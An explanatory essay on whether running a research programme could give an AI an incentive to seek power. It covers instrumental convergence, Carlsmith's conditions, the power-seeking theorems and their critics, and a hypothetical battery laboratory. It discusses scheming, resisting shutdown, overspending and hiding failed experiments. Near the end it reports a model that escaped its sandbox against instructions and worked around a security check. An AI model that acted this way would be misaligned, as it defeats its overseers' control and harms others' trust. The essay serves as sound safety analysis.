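# Which parts of managing a research programme give an AI a reason to seek power

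## What does managing a research programme involve?

A research programme is an organised effort that directs people, money and equipment towards a set of scientific problems. Examples include the Human Genome Project and, on a smaller scale, a company's search for a new antibiotic. Until recently, the manager of such a programme was always a person. AI systems now do a growing share of research work, so it is reasonable to ask what would happen if one also took over the management. One worry is that the job itself would give the system a reason, or the means, to gain more power than its task requires.

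Power here means the general ability to bring about outcomes, through resources, access, influence over people or continuing to operate. An instrumental incentive is a reason to want something because it helps with a further goal. For example, someone saving for a house and someone saving for a sea voyage have the same instrumental incentive to earn money. Many writers on AI risk argue that power is useful for nearly any goal, and that even a system with harmless aims could therefore have an instrumental incentive to acquire it.

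### Normal science and the hope attached to it

The worry differs between kinds of research. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called research "normal science" when it solves problems within a framework, or "paradigm", that its practitioners already accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists get both their puzzles and the tools for solving them from a paradigm. A mature science alternates between normal periods and revolutions, in which the community adopts a new paradigm after troublesome anomalies have shaken confidence in the old one. Most scientists spend their careers on what Kuhn called "mop-up work". They measure important facts more exactly, bring theory and observation into closer agreement, and work out what the theory implies where it is still vague.

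Kuhn gives the example of the gravitational constant. Newton's theory implied that two unit masses a unit distance apart attract each other with the same force anywhere in the universe, but Newton could solve his own problems without knowing how strong that force was. For a century after he published, nobody built an apparatus that could measure it. Henry Cavendish did so in the 1790s, and experimenters have been improving on his value ever since. Cavendish could be sure from the theory that a stable number existed, and he knew what would count as having measured it, but he had to find a way to do so. In all of Kuhn's "puzzles", a solution surely exists and rules limit what may count as one, but how to reach it is in doubt. A jigsaw with pieces drawn at random from two different boxes is not a puzzle in this sense, because it may have no solution. Kuhn thought that finding a cure for cancer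 was often not a puzzle for the same reason.

Some people hope that an AI that kept to normal science could be safe and still transformative, meaning that its results would change the economy or society as much as the largest past technologies did. There is some evidence that it could be transformative. Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence was a well-posed problem within accepted biochemistry, and DeepMind's AlphaFold made such good progress on it that a public database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins (King 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). AI also seems to do best on puzzles like this. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery with AI, AI's greatest successes so far have generally been solutions to highly specific problems, in programmes that human scientists designed and directed, and no AI system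 has yet made a discovery comparable to the great paradigm changes. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by giving AI agents a part in the whole research cycle (Jeannot 2026, *The Industrialization of Research*). Even if it succeeds, doubling the output of normal science would not necessarily be transformative.

The second half, safety, rests more on argument than on any record. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described a future in which many separate AI services, each performing a task, automate research and development under concrete human goals. On his account, these services can produce agents, but progress does not depend on agents. LessWrong's entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Normal science seems to fit this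 definition well, since a puzzle has a clear end point. Once Cavendish had his number to the accuracy he wanted, more money or more assistants would not have helped with that task.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues went further in the same direction. They proposed a "Scientist AI", which United Nations University's *Beyond AGI* describes as built to understand the world rather than act in it. Their reason, given in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so as to avoid unwanted behaviour. Such a system could help with a research programme, but someone else would have to run it.

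Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that the AI systems that are safe are not the ones that would be transformative. They grant that an AI can be both safe and economically useful for tasks such as writing relatively simple code. But they argue that such an AI could not greatly speed up research, because it would lack skills such as designing novel experiments and working out theories from data. Large scientific projects have to be specified by their outcomes, since nobody knows the steps in advance, much as one might ask for a cake without giving an exact recipe. They think an AI that can reach such an outcome despite unforeseen obstacles will be well described as pursuing a goal, and that current training methods are too imprecise to make it the goal people intended.

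Their central example is curing cancer, which is also Kuhn's example of a problem that is often not a puzzle. So the objection applies most strongly to work outside normal science. It also applies to some normal science, since Cavendish too had a result to aim at and no recipe for reaching it. With a puzzle, there is an agreed test of success and good reason to think it can be met, but it is not obvious that this is enough to answer the objection.

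### Solving a puzzle and running a programme

Even if the hope survives that objection, it depends partly on who manages the work. Jeannot recounts that in February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, had solved a combinatorics problem that Knuth had been working on for several weeks. The model took a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration. Knuth supplied the question, the model needed no laboratory or staff, and nobody had to decide months into the work whether to keep funding it. Much of normal science is less self-contained. Kuhn remarked that its special apparatus had demanded "first-rate talent, much time, and considerable financial backing", and cited synchrotrons and radio telescopes as examples of how far researchers will go to get facts that are important under their paradigm.

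People who study cooperative work use the term articulation work for assigning interdependent tasks, putting them in order, fitting the results together and repairing what breaks. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this idea together with Kuhn's categories in *Puzzles to Paradigms*, a survey of AI systems in research. They treat the kind of science and the stage of the work as separate dimensions. Reviewing the literature and carrying out a laboratory protocol, for example, can both be normal science but need quite different coordination. They also describe procedural drift, in which an agent departs from the agreed procedure or its constraints while the final output still looks like a success. A score for solving the puzzle would not reveal this failure. They coded a selection of systems by their own scheme, so the survey supports treating drift as a risk to look for but does not measure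 how common it is.

The same separation appears in the scale of AI autonomy in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). At the second level, a human provides the scientific direction, and the AI completes a defined part of the work in a finite number of steps, then returns control to the human. At the third level, the AI conducts the whole cycle of discovery, while the human sets broad directions and checks the discoveries. Wei and colleagues write the AI's objective at this level as an infinite sum over future steps of the information it gains about its hypotheses, with later gains discounted. The AI invents new scientific frameworks only at the fourth level, which they present as a future prospect.

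On this scale, an AI can take over most of the management of research, with an open-ended objective, well before it goes beyond normal science. The formula is an idealisation. Coscientist, a third-level system on this scale, researched, designed and carried out a chemical reaction, which is far from an endless programme. But keeping an AI to accepted theories and keeping it to bounded tasks are separate restrictions, and the argument for safety depends almost entirely on the second.

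### A two-year search for a better electrolyte

An invented example makes the management easier to see. A battery company wants a better electrolyte, the material through which ions travel between a battery's two electrodes. In most lithium-ion cells it is a lithium salt dissolved in a blend of organic solvents. The company sets aside two years and a fixed sum, and it wants a mixture that lets a cell keep 80 per cent of its capacity after a thousand charges at a higher voltage than the current mixture can withstand. Nobody expects to overturn electrochemistry. A strict Kuhnian might object that no theory guarantees that a suitable mixture exists. Liang and colleagues ask only for accepted goals, methods and criteria of evaluation, and by that looser standard the search is ordinary normal science. Whoever runs it has at least six jobs:

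- Choosing the question. The company could have gone after faster charging or lower fire risk, and either would have led to different chemistry.
- Planning the campaign. A thousand charges take months, so the mixtures that go into the final tests have to be ready well before the end, and the early screening has to be quick enough to allow that.
- Buying instruments. The laboratory needs sealed cabinets that keep out air and moisture, machines that charge and discharge cells, and computing time for simulations.
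- Running the instruments, which means blending solvents, filling cells, heating them and sometimes letting one fail on purpose.
- Hiring and directing staff: chemists, technicians, and perhaps an outside firm for safety tests.
- Deciding when to stop, whether because a mixture has passed, because the remaining candidates look hopeless, or because the money would do more good elsewhere.

Four features of this work could plausibly be relevant to power-seeking. The first is the planning horizon, or how far ahead the manager must look when choosing the next step. In the electrolyte search it reaches nearly two years, since a test in month eighteen may depend on a machine ordered in month three. The second is control over money, instrument time and computing power. Part of a budget may be discretionary, meaning the manager can allocate it without asking anyone.

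Actuation is the ability to change things outside the system itself, especially in the physical world. In the battery laboratory, it would mean operating the robots that mix and heat flammable liquids. An AI can have this feature and little else. For example, King describes self-driving laboratories that choose, carry out and analyse physical experiments on their own within a defined domain. He lists a direct connection between scientific reasoning and dangerous physical actions among the dangers of AI in science. Directing people, the last of the four features, covers assigning work, judging it, and having a say in who joins and leaves the team.

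Two kinds of decision arise across these features. Direction-setting is deciding which questions to study and which experiments to run. It happens once on a large scale, when the company chooses high voltage over fast charging, and every week on a small scale, when someone reads the latest results and picks the next forty mixtures. King thinks human scientists are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. Authorization is approving decisions that are costly, far-reaching or hard to reverse, such as buying the most expensive machine, heating a cell until it might catch fire, dismissing a chemist or ending the programme early.

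The features and the decisions don't always go together. Suppose an AI operates the robots but follows a list that the chemists wrote, and a person approves every purchase. It has actuation but makes neither kind of decision. Another AI might control no equipment or money but recommend each week's experiments to technicians who always follow its advice. In practice, it sets much of the programme's direction, whatever its formal role.

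A research programme may need a feature without the AI within it needing that feature too. The electrolyte search certainly needs someone who can plan a year ahead and someone who can buy a machine, but neither has to be the AI. The chemists could use a model that only proposes mixtures and manage the plan, the purchases and the staff themselves, though the search might then be slower.

Barnett and Gillen infer what the AI must be like from what large projects require. The inference is fair if the AI does nearly everything, which is the case they have in mind. They point out that an AI that made research thirty times faster would be doing about 97 per cent of the work, and they think it could very likely do effectively all of it. Drexler holds that people can guide and monitor research from outside its fast inner loop without slowing it down. For the battery company, the disagreement comes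 down to whether direction-setting and authorization fit into the remaining 3 per cent.

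## When does a task give its holder a reason to seek power?

Suppose the battery company gives all six jobs to an AI. The brief includes a target, two years and a fixed budget, but nothing about power. A capable system might still try to get a bigger budget, more computing time or assurance that nobody will switch it off in month ten, because each would make it more likely to find the electrolyte.

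### The claim that power serves most goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He thought sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that remain unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His best-known example, from a talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a machine whose only goal is to play chess. He predicted that once it was powerful enough, it would break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

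In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalised this into a thesis he called instrumental convergence. It holds that some things raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal (something an agent values for its own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would disrupt their other plans, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, an AI could resist being switched off without fearing anything.

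His argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". Such an agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still around later, so it has a reason to stay around. The argument would not apply to an agent whose goal concerned only the present moment.

Finding power useful is not enough to make someone seek it. A bookkeeper who steals from her employer probably has debts or some other use for the money, but she also has access to the accounts and knows how to hide a transfer. A feature of a job can likewise contribute to power-seeking by supplying a reason (it makes extra power useful), means (it puts power within reach) or skill (it trains the abilities needed to get power). A robot arm, for example, gives an AI means but no obvious reason to misuse them, while a two-year deadline may well make extra resources worth having without putting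 them within reach.

### Carlsmith's prerequisites

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith relied on a version of Bostrom's thesis. He argued that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over them if their objectives were problematic. In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had left the idea too vague. An AI with some motivation that favours power may still not seek it, because its other motivations may count against doing so and it may have better options. He therefore listed the conditions that must hold before an AI "goes rogue", his term for seeking power in problematic and unintended ways.

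He calls one set of conditions agency prerequisites. The AI must be able to search over plans and choose among them by some criterion, and its behaviour must result from that process. A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their consequences. The AI must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it must consider at least one plan that involves going rogue.

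Under the motivation prerequisites, an AI must care, at least in part, about outcomes in the world over a long enough time to gain power and then use it. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has a coding task due in ten minutes. Hacking into a large supply of computing power might help in principle, but the AI would not have time to do it.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet these conditions, or come close, because useful autonomous work, such as designing and running a new science experiment, requires most of them. He is less sure about the time horizon. He sees no strong commercial argument for AIs that optimise over unlimited periods, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. When he discusses dangerous agents, he generally has in mind objectives that reach more than a month ahead, and the electrolyte search's objective reaches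 well beyond that.

This leaves the incentive prerequisites, which Carlsmith thinks people neglect. Here the AI compares its best rogue option with its best permitted one. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to leave the country and live under another name. Her choice depends on how happy she is with her present job ("satisfaction"), how much she wants $10 million under those circumstances ("ambition"), how much she minds lying and stealing ("inhibition") and how much she wants to avoid being caught ("failure aversion").

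In symbols, which are not Carlsmith's, let S be the value of the best permitted option, A the value of the pay-out, I the agent's dislike of what it must do to get there, F its dislike of failure, and p its chance of success. Going rogue is then the better choice if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

If prison would be as bad for the employee as life on the run with $10 million would be good, the two outcomes cancel out at even odds. She therefore stays in her job as long as she thinks it is better than nothing.

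Classic arguments about superintelligence leave most of these terms out. They concern a system that can take over the world very easily and by many routes. Such a system can ignore the risk of failure, since it will almost certainly succeed, and it can usually find a route that avoids anything it dislikes doing. So even a slight preference for having the power is enough reason to seek it. But an AI that runs a battery laboratory might fail if it sought power, and the company might notice the attempt. Within its permitted role, it already has a funded research programme with much of what the task needs.

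### The instrument-buying model

A small calculation shows how the value of extra resources depends on the goal. Imagine a research manager that works for N periods and gets one result in each. It can instead spend c periods obtaining a new instrument, with no results in the meantime, and then get 1 + g results in every later period. Without the instrument it ends with N results, and with the instrument it ends with (N − c)(1 + g). Buying pays when

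N > c(1 + g)/g.

N is the manager's goal horizon, meaning how far into the future it cares about outcomes, which need not match how long it works. If the instrument takes two periods to obtain and raises output by half (c = 2, g = 0.5), the threshold is six periods. With a horizon of five periods, getting the instrument yields 4.5 results, against 5 without it, so the manager should just start work. With a horizon of ten, getting it yields 12 results against 10, so the manager should get it, though its character is the same in both cases.

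Suppose the work never ends, but the manager values a result at a fixed fraction, γ (gamma), of what the same result would be worth one period earlier. Buying the instrument is then worthwhile only if γ² × 1.5 exceeds 1, so γ must be above about 0.82. A manager that discounts by a fifth each period (γ = 0.8) would never buy it, however long the work lasted.

The effect grows very quickly if the manager can buy repeatedly and each new instrument again multiplies output by 1.5. Another purchase then increases total output whenever more than six periods remain. With 24 periods, which could be the months of the electrolyte search, the best plan is to spend the first 18 acquiring nine instruments and only the last six doing research. This gives about 231 results, compared with 24 if the manager buys nothing. No real laboratory would see gains like that for long, since instruments get in each other's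 way and somebody has to run them. But the calculation shows how a manager with no interest in equipment for its own sake could spend most of its time getting more.

Buying a good instrument is reasonable, and a human manager with the same figures should buy one too. Acquiring resources becomes a safety problem if the manager does it without the company's approval, or keeps doing it long after the task has stopped requiring it. The manager's temptation to do this depends heavily on whether the goal is open-ended, meaning that more is always better, or a fixed target that the manager either meets or misses.

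So far, the manager has wanted as many results as possible. Now suppose it wants only one success, each try succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the instrument gives it 1.5 tries per period. Over ten periods without the instrument, its chance of at least one success is 89.3 per cent. Buying the instrument gives it twelve tries instead of ten and raises the chance to 93.1 per cent.

| Periods | Results without buying | Results with buying | Chance of one success without buying | Chance of one success with buying |
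|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 89.3% | 93.1% |
| 20 | 20 | 27 | 98.8% | 99.8% |

A longer horizon makes the instrument more valuable to the manager with the open-ended goal. For the manager with the fixed target, the benefit is less than four percentage points at ten periods and less than one at twenty, so a modest penalty is enough to deter it from buying without permission. At ten periods, the penalty only has to exceed about 4 per cent of the value of success.

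The two managers also differ in how much risk of being caught they would accept. Suppose the company closes the programme if it discovers an unapproved purchase, and the manager then loses everything. At ten periods, a 4 per cent risk of discovery is enough to deter the manager with the fixed target, while the manager with the open-ended goal would accept a risk of up to 17 per cent. At twenty periods, the figures are about 1 per cent and 26 per cent.

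A fixed target does not always weaken the manager's reason to seek power. If each try has only a 2 per cent chance of success, ten periods give the manager an 18.3 per cent chance without the instrument and 21.5 per cent with it. The gain is only 3.2 percentage points, but it raises the manager's chance by more than a sixth, so the manager would accept a 15 per cent risk of losing everything to get the instrument. A manager whose target is far out of reach behaves much like one that wants as much as possible. This is one reason it matters whether a problem is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. A puzzle has an expected solution and known methods, which usually improve the odds, though some puzzles are still very hard.

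The benefit never falls quite to zero, either. Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that is asked to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has made one. In the model, the equivalent is the rise from 98.8 to 99.8 per cent. If the manager sees no cost or risk in buying, that one-point rise is reason enough to buy. A fixed target means that a smaller cost or risk will deter the manager, but there still has to be one.

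The company can also improve the permitted option. If the manager may ask for the instrument and gets an answer at once, it has no reason to break the rule, since asking gives the same 12 results. If approval takes a full period, asking gives 10.5 results. That is still better than doing without the instrument, but breaking the rule now gives 1.5 more results than keeping it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

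In the instrument-buying model, the manager's goal was known. Instrumental convergence is meant to predict what an agent will do when its goal is unknown, and several researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. The most influential attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and his colleagues. The philosopher David Thorstad explains their results in detail and then criticises them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

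Turner and his colleagues use a Markov decision process. This is a model with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a reward for being in each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent with γ near 0 cares almost entirely about the next step, and one with γ near 1 cares nearly as much about the distant future. They define the power of a state s as

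Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, since its goal is unknown. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

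They then compare states by the futures they leave open. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most reward functions. A companion theorem covers actions that lead into separate regions. If one region contains a copy of the other, entering the larger region is the best choice at least as often as entering the smaller one.

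"Most" here comes from counting the ways rewards can be assigned. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of two rooms, and that it judges the options by where it ends up. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three end states in six orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the agent does best by staying on. With a hundred rooms, shutdown would be best in only one of every 101 orders, because it leads to only one of the 101 end states.

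Both theorems hold for any discount rate γ below 1, so in the cases they cover even an impatient agent tends to keep its options open. The conclusion that agents tend to avoid shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward without discounting. Turner and his colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1 the best policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. That conjecture is the part most relevant to a research budget. The instrument-buying model gives some support to the idea that patience matters, but acquiring resources usually takes time or money, and the theorems apply only when one set of futures contains a copy of the other.

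### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks that the usual argument for power-seeking wrongly infers that it is rational to pursue resources from the claim that they are valuable to have, which may well be true. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk.

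Gallow grants his opponents the assumption that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, then asks which choices those desires would favour. He finds a tendency towards choices that leave less to chance, keep one's desires as they are, or allow more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. One might object that a single decision is a poor test, since resources are attractive for what they make possible later. His result about later choices partly answers this objection, but he insists that having more choices is not the same as having more power in any ordinary sense, since more choices take longer to consider and may make others resentful.

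Thorstad separates three claims. The weakest is that certain things would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many agents would pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that humanity permanently lost control. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, but he thinks defenders of the argument mostly prove something weaker. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

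His criticism of Turner and his colleagues includes a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents really would choose this way, designers could make them safe by giving them a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would not, because it would see that all those states are much the same, then counting states is also a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

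He also doubts that the counting can tell us much about any particular agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he narrowly escaped being one, because his values came from his upbringing, not from a random shuffle. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), makes the corresponding point about AI. The theorems assume almost nothing about an AI's designers, but predicting its behaviour requires considering what they will choose to reward.

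These objections seriously weaken the idea that catastrophe follows from instrumental reasoning alone, but they are less reassuring for the battery company. An AI manager that quietly overspends, or hides a failing experiment so that nobody cancels the programme, has sought more power than its task calls for without threatening humanity. Thorstad's middle claim is enough for this kind of power-seeking, and he grants that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. The company also knows a good deal about its manager's goal, because it wrote the brief. It needs to know whether this goal, with these options, gives the manager a reason to seek extra resources, which requires the kind of comparison Carlsmith proposes.

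Thorstad's optimism about goals is less well supported. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is decent evidence that language models understand such instructions better than the crude optimisers of older thought experiments. But a system might not act on this understanding over months of unsupervised work, and Thorstad's earlier paper treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate. The behaviour of long-running models is better evidence than their answers in a conversation.

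### Tarsney's partial defence

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees with the critics about the existing proofs but thinks there is still some truth in the claim. He drops the step-by-step rewards that Turner and his colleagues assume. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and picks whatever has the highest expected value. Each position in the tree makes certain lotteries available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

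Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery the second does, and others besides. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept some small risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power could have this effect, because they help with nearly any project. Survival also fits, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened without it, while keeping its other options. This need not contradict Gallow, because Tarsney's comparison leaves out what an agent might give up to survive, and he admits that real choices almost always involve trade-offs.

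Power often stops being a useful guide once there are trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can work for every kind of unknown goal. In the ten-outcome case of his proof, an agent chooses between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 25 per cent chance and splits the remaining 75 per cent equally among the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option and rule that outcome out, which gives it a 100 per cent chance of a good result instead of about 92 per cent. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of a good result instead of about 11 per cent. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices.

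A research manager could easily have to choose whether to spend part of the electrolyte budget on safety tests that prevent one disaster or on a faster machine that improves the odds of one breakthrough. Which option counts as seeking power depends on the manager's goal.

Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes much stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every goal would favour that position, unless the agent could already expect a very good outcome without it or stood to lose a great deal by trying. The general argument supports few predictions in a world of many competing powers, where grabbing for more is risky and closes off other options. The AI at the battery company is in that kind of world, so what it might do with the budget depends on the details of its goal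 and circumstances, and the usefulness of money is not enough to predict it.

Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends ordering pizza will all go along with whatever anyone suggests, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Laboratory resources usually can't be shared this way. When the AI uses the charging machines, the chemists can't, and money it spends on simulations can't be spent on staff.

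### How training could supply the reason

The battery company can write a fixed target into the system's brief, but what the system pursues also depends on its training. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value collecting the keys too. When the researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys had been useful for opening chests, but the agent kept gathering them when more keys no longer helped.

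Carlsmith considers a similar possibility for power. An AI might come to value power for its own sake because power was useful during training and the training reinforced it. He sets this case aside because it departs from the traditional argument, which relies on power being useful for most goals. This case would instead require showing that a particular kind of training produces this particular motive. Thorstad thinks broad training makes such mistakes less likely, since a model that has learned from text on nearly every subject can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. The possibility matters a great deal for a research manager, though, because a fixed target would be little protection if years of practice at running programmes had taught the system to value budgets.

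Some AI safety researchers think training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes in the world instead of the system's output itself, and when those outcomes lie further in the future. The risk also rises, in their view, when the system acts and gets feedback in a tight loop, and when its actions must work through more of the world to produce the result. An extreme case would be a system that takes many actions a second for years and is rewarded according to a company's share price. Any competent system trained this way would almost have to be good at pushing the world towards a chosen state. The opposite extreme is a system that learns to make accurate predictions and gets no reward for what people do with them. Reinforcement learning for current language models lies in between, because it rewards outcomes, but usually over much shorter stretches of work.

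This argument is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how the risk changes along that range. A system trained only to predict may also need far more computing power to become equally good at a task such as curing cancer. The extra computing power might itself make the system more agent-like, so the safer method could lose some of its advantage.

The battery company could train an AI manager by rewarding it whenever a cell lasts a thousand charges. The reward would come months later and would depend on suppliers, technicians and the cell's chemistry. The company could instead train a system to predict how long each mixture will last, check the predictions against the laboratory's records, and let the chemists decide which mixtures to make.

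## Does a long planning horizon create that reason?

In the instrument-buying model, extra equipment became more attractive when the manager's goal horizon was longer. The electrolyte search lasts two years, but the length of a programme doesn't determine its manager's goal horizon. The search's length therefore doesn't show that any AI fit to run it would have a reason to seek power.

### Three kinds of horizon

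Researchers use "long-horizon" loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on AI agents and found that authors often confuse tasks that take many steps, models that can read a lot of text at once, and systems that remember things between sessions. That distinction helps engineers, but it leaves out what the system is aiming at. For power-seeking, a different division is more useful:

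- The goal horizon, as in the instrument-buying model, is how far ahead a system cares about outcomes.
- Task length is how long a system works without a person stepping in, or how long the same work would take a skilled person.
- The training horizon is the span of behaviour over which training rewards the system. In reinforcement learning this span is usually an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task. Training makes the actions that led to a high total reward in the episode more likely next time.

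Suppose the battery company uses a system that starts afresh every morning. It reads the two-year plan, the laboratory's records and the previous day's notes, then works until six o'clock, when the chief chemist scores what it did. Its only goal is a high score for that day. One day in month three it orders a charging machine that the search will need in month eighteen, and the chemist gives it a high score because she can see why the machine will matter. The system is helping to carry out a two-year plan, even though its own goal ends each day.

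This system has almost no reason to stop anyone switching it off in month ten. It also has no reason to seek a bigger budget for next year, unless asking for one raises today's score. It could still misbehave, perhaps by flattering the chemist or hiding a failed cell until tomorrow, but few ways of gaining power would raise its score by six o'clock.

Restarting a system every day doesn't by itself shorten its goal horizon. A system that runs for one day but wants the company to have a good electrolyte in two years has a two-year goal horizon. It could leave notes urging its successors to pad the budget, and successors with the same goal might well follow them. Conversely, a system could work for months without a break and care only about the current day's score.

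Only the goal horizon directly gives a system a reason to seek power, because extra power is useful only for outcomes that come after the system has obtained it. A longer task mostly gives the system more opportunities. Suppose a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing something seriously unwanted in any given hour, and that the hours are independent. The chance of at least one such act is about 0.8 per cent over an eight-hour task and about 63 per cent over a thousand hours, even though the system's motives are the same in both cases.

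Task length and training horizon might still lengthen the goal horizon. If training rewarded a system only when a two-year campaign succeeded, it would reinforce early actions that helped the campaign succeed, and caring about the outcome two years ahead would be one way to do well. Task length could matter because people who assign long tasks usually state long-term goals. A system that adopts the goals in its instructions could then acquire a two-year horizon even if its training episodes were short.

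### Goals that reach beyond the episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith compared several kinds of misaligned AI that could perform well in training. One kind wants as much reward as possible within the current episode. Another, which he calls a schemer, performs well because it expects doing so to help it gain power later, so its goals extend beyond the episode.

Suppose it will be at least six months before any AI could take power from people or seize control of the process that assigns reward. An AI that only wants reward within a shorter episode has no incentive to join a plan to do either. It would even have an incentive to report other AIs' plans to people if that earned it reward. A schemer, however, could start preparing immediately.

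Developers can also detect the reward-seeking AI more easily than the schemer. They can put it in a situation where bad behaviour really does earn more reward, and it should reveal itself by behaving badly. They don't know what to offer a schemer, which may decide that waiting is worth more.

Carlsmith warns that this reassurance weakens as episodes get longer, and developers who want AIs to do long tasks may well train them on long episodes. An episode can also be lengthened by accident. If an AI comes to care that the number recording its reward never changes, it has an incentive to protect that record indefinitely. He therefore advises care in editing the rewards for past episodes. The battery company could easily make this mistake, because the chief chemist's scores in month three are guesses and it would be natural to correct them in month twenty-four, once the cells have passed or failed.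 A system trained on the corrected scores could learn to care about what happens in month twenty-four.

Short episodes don't guarantee short-term goals. An AI with a two-year goal can score just as well in a one-day episode as an AI that cares only about that day, so we can't tell them apart from the rewards alone.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI then let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring, and it did things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its existing tests.

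In one case, the model found a significant improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the contest's instructions and, after trying for about an hour, got out of its sandbox (a restricted computing environment) to post there. Earlier models had given up on posting the result. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

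In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately. It tried to recover them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, partly by improving its memory for instructions. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. The existing controls had mostly checked one action at a time, which can miss a series of acceptable steps that leads to a result nobody would have approved.

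Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI gave no counts and noted that a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour. When it published its account, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no further serious circumvention.

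### Persistence, forgetting or a wish for power

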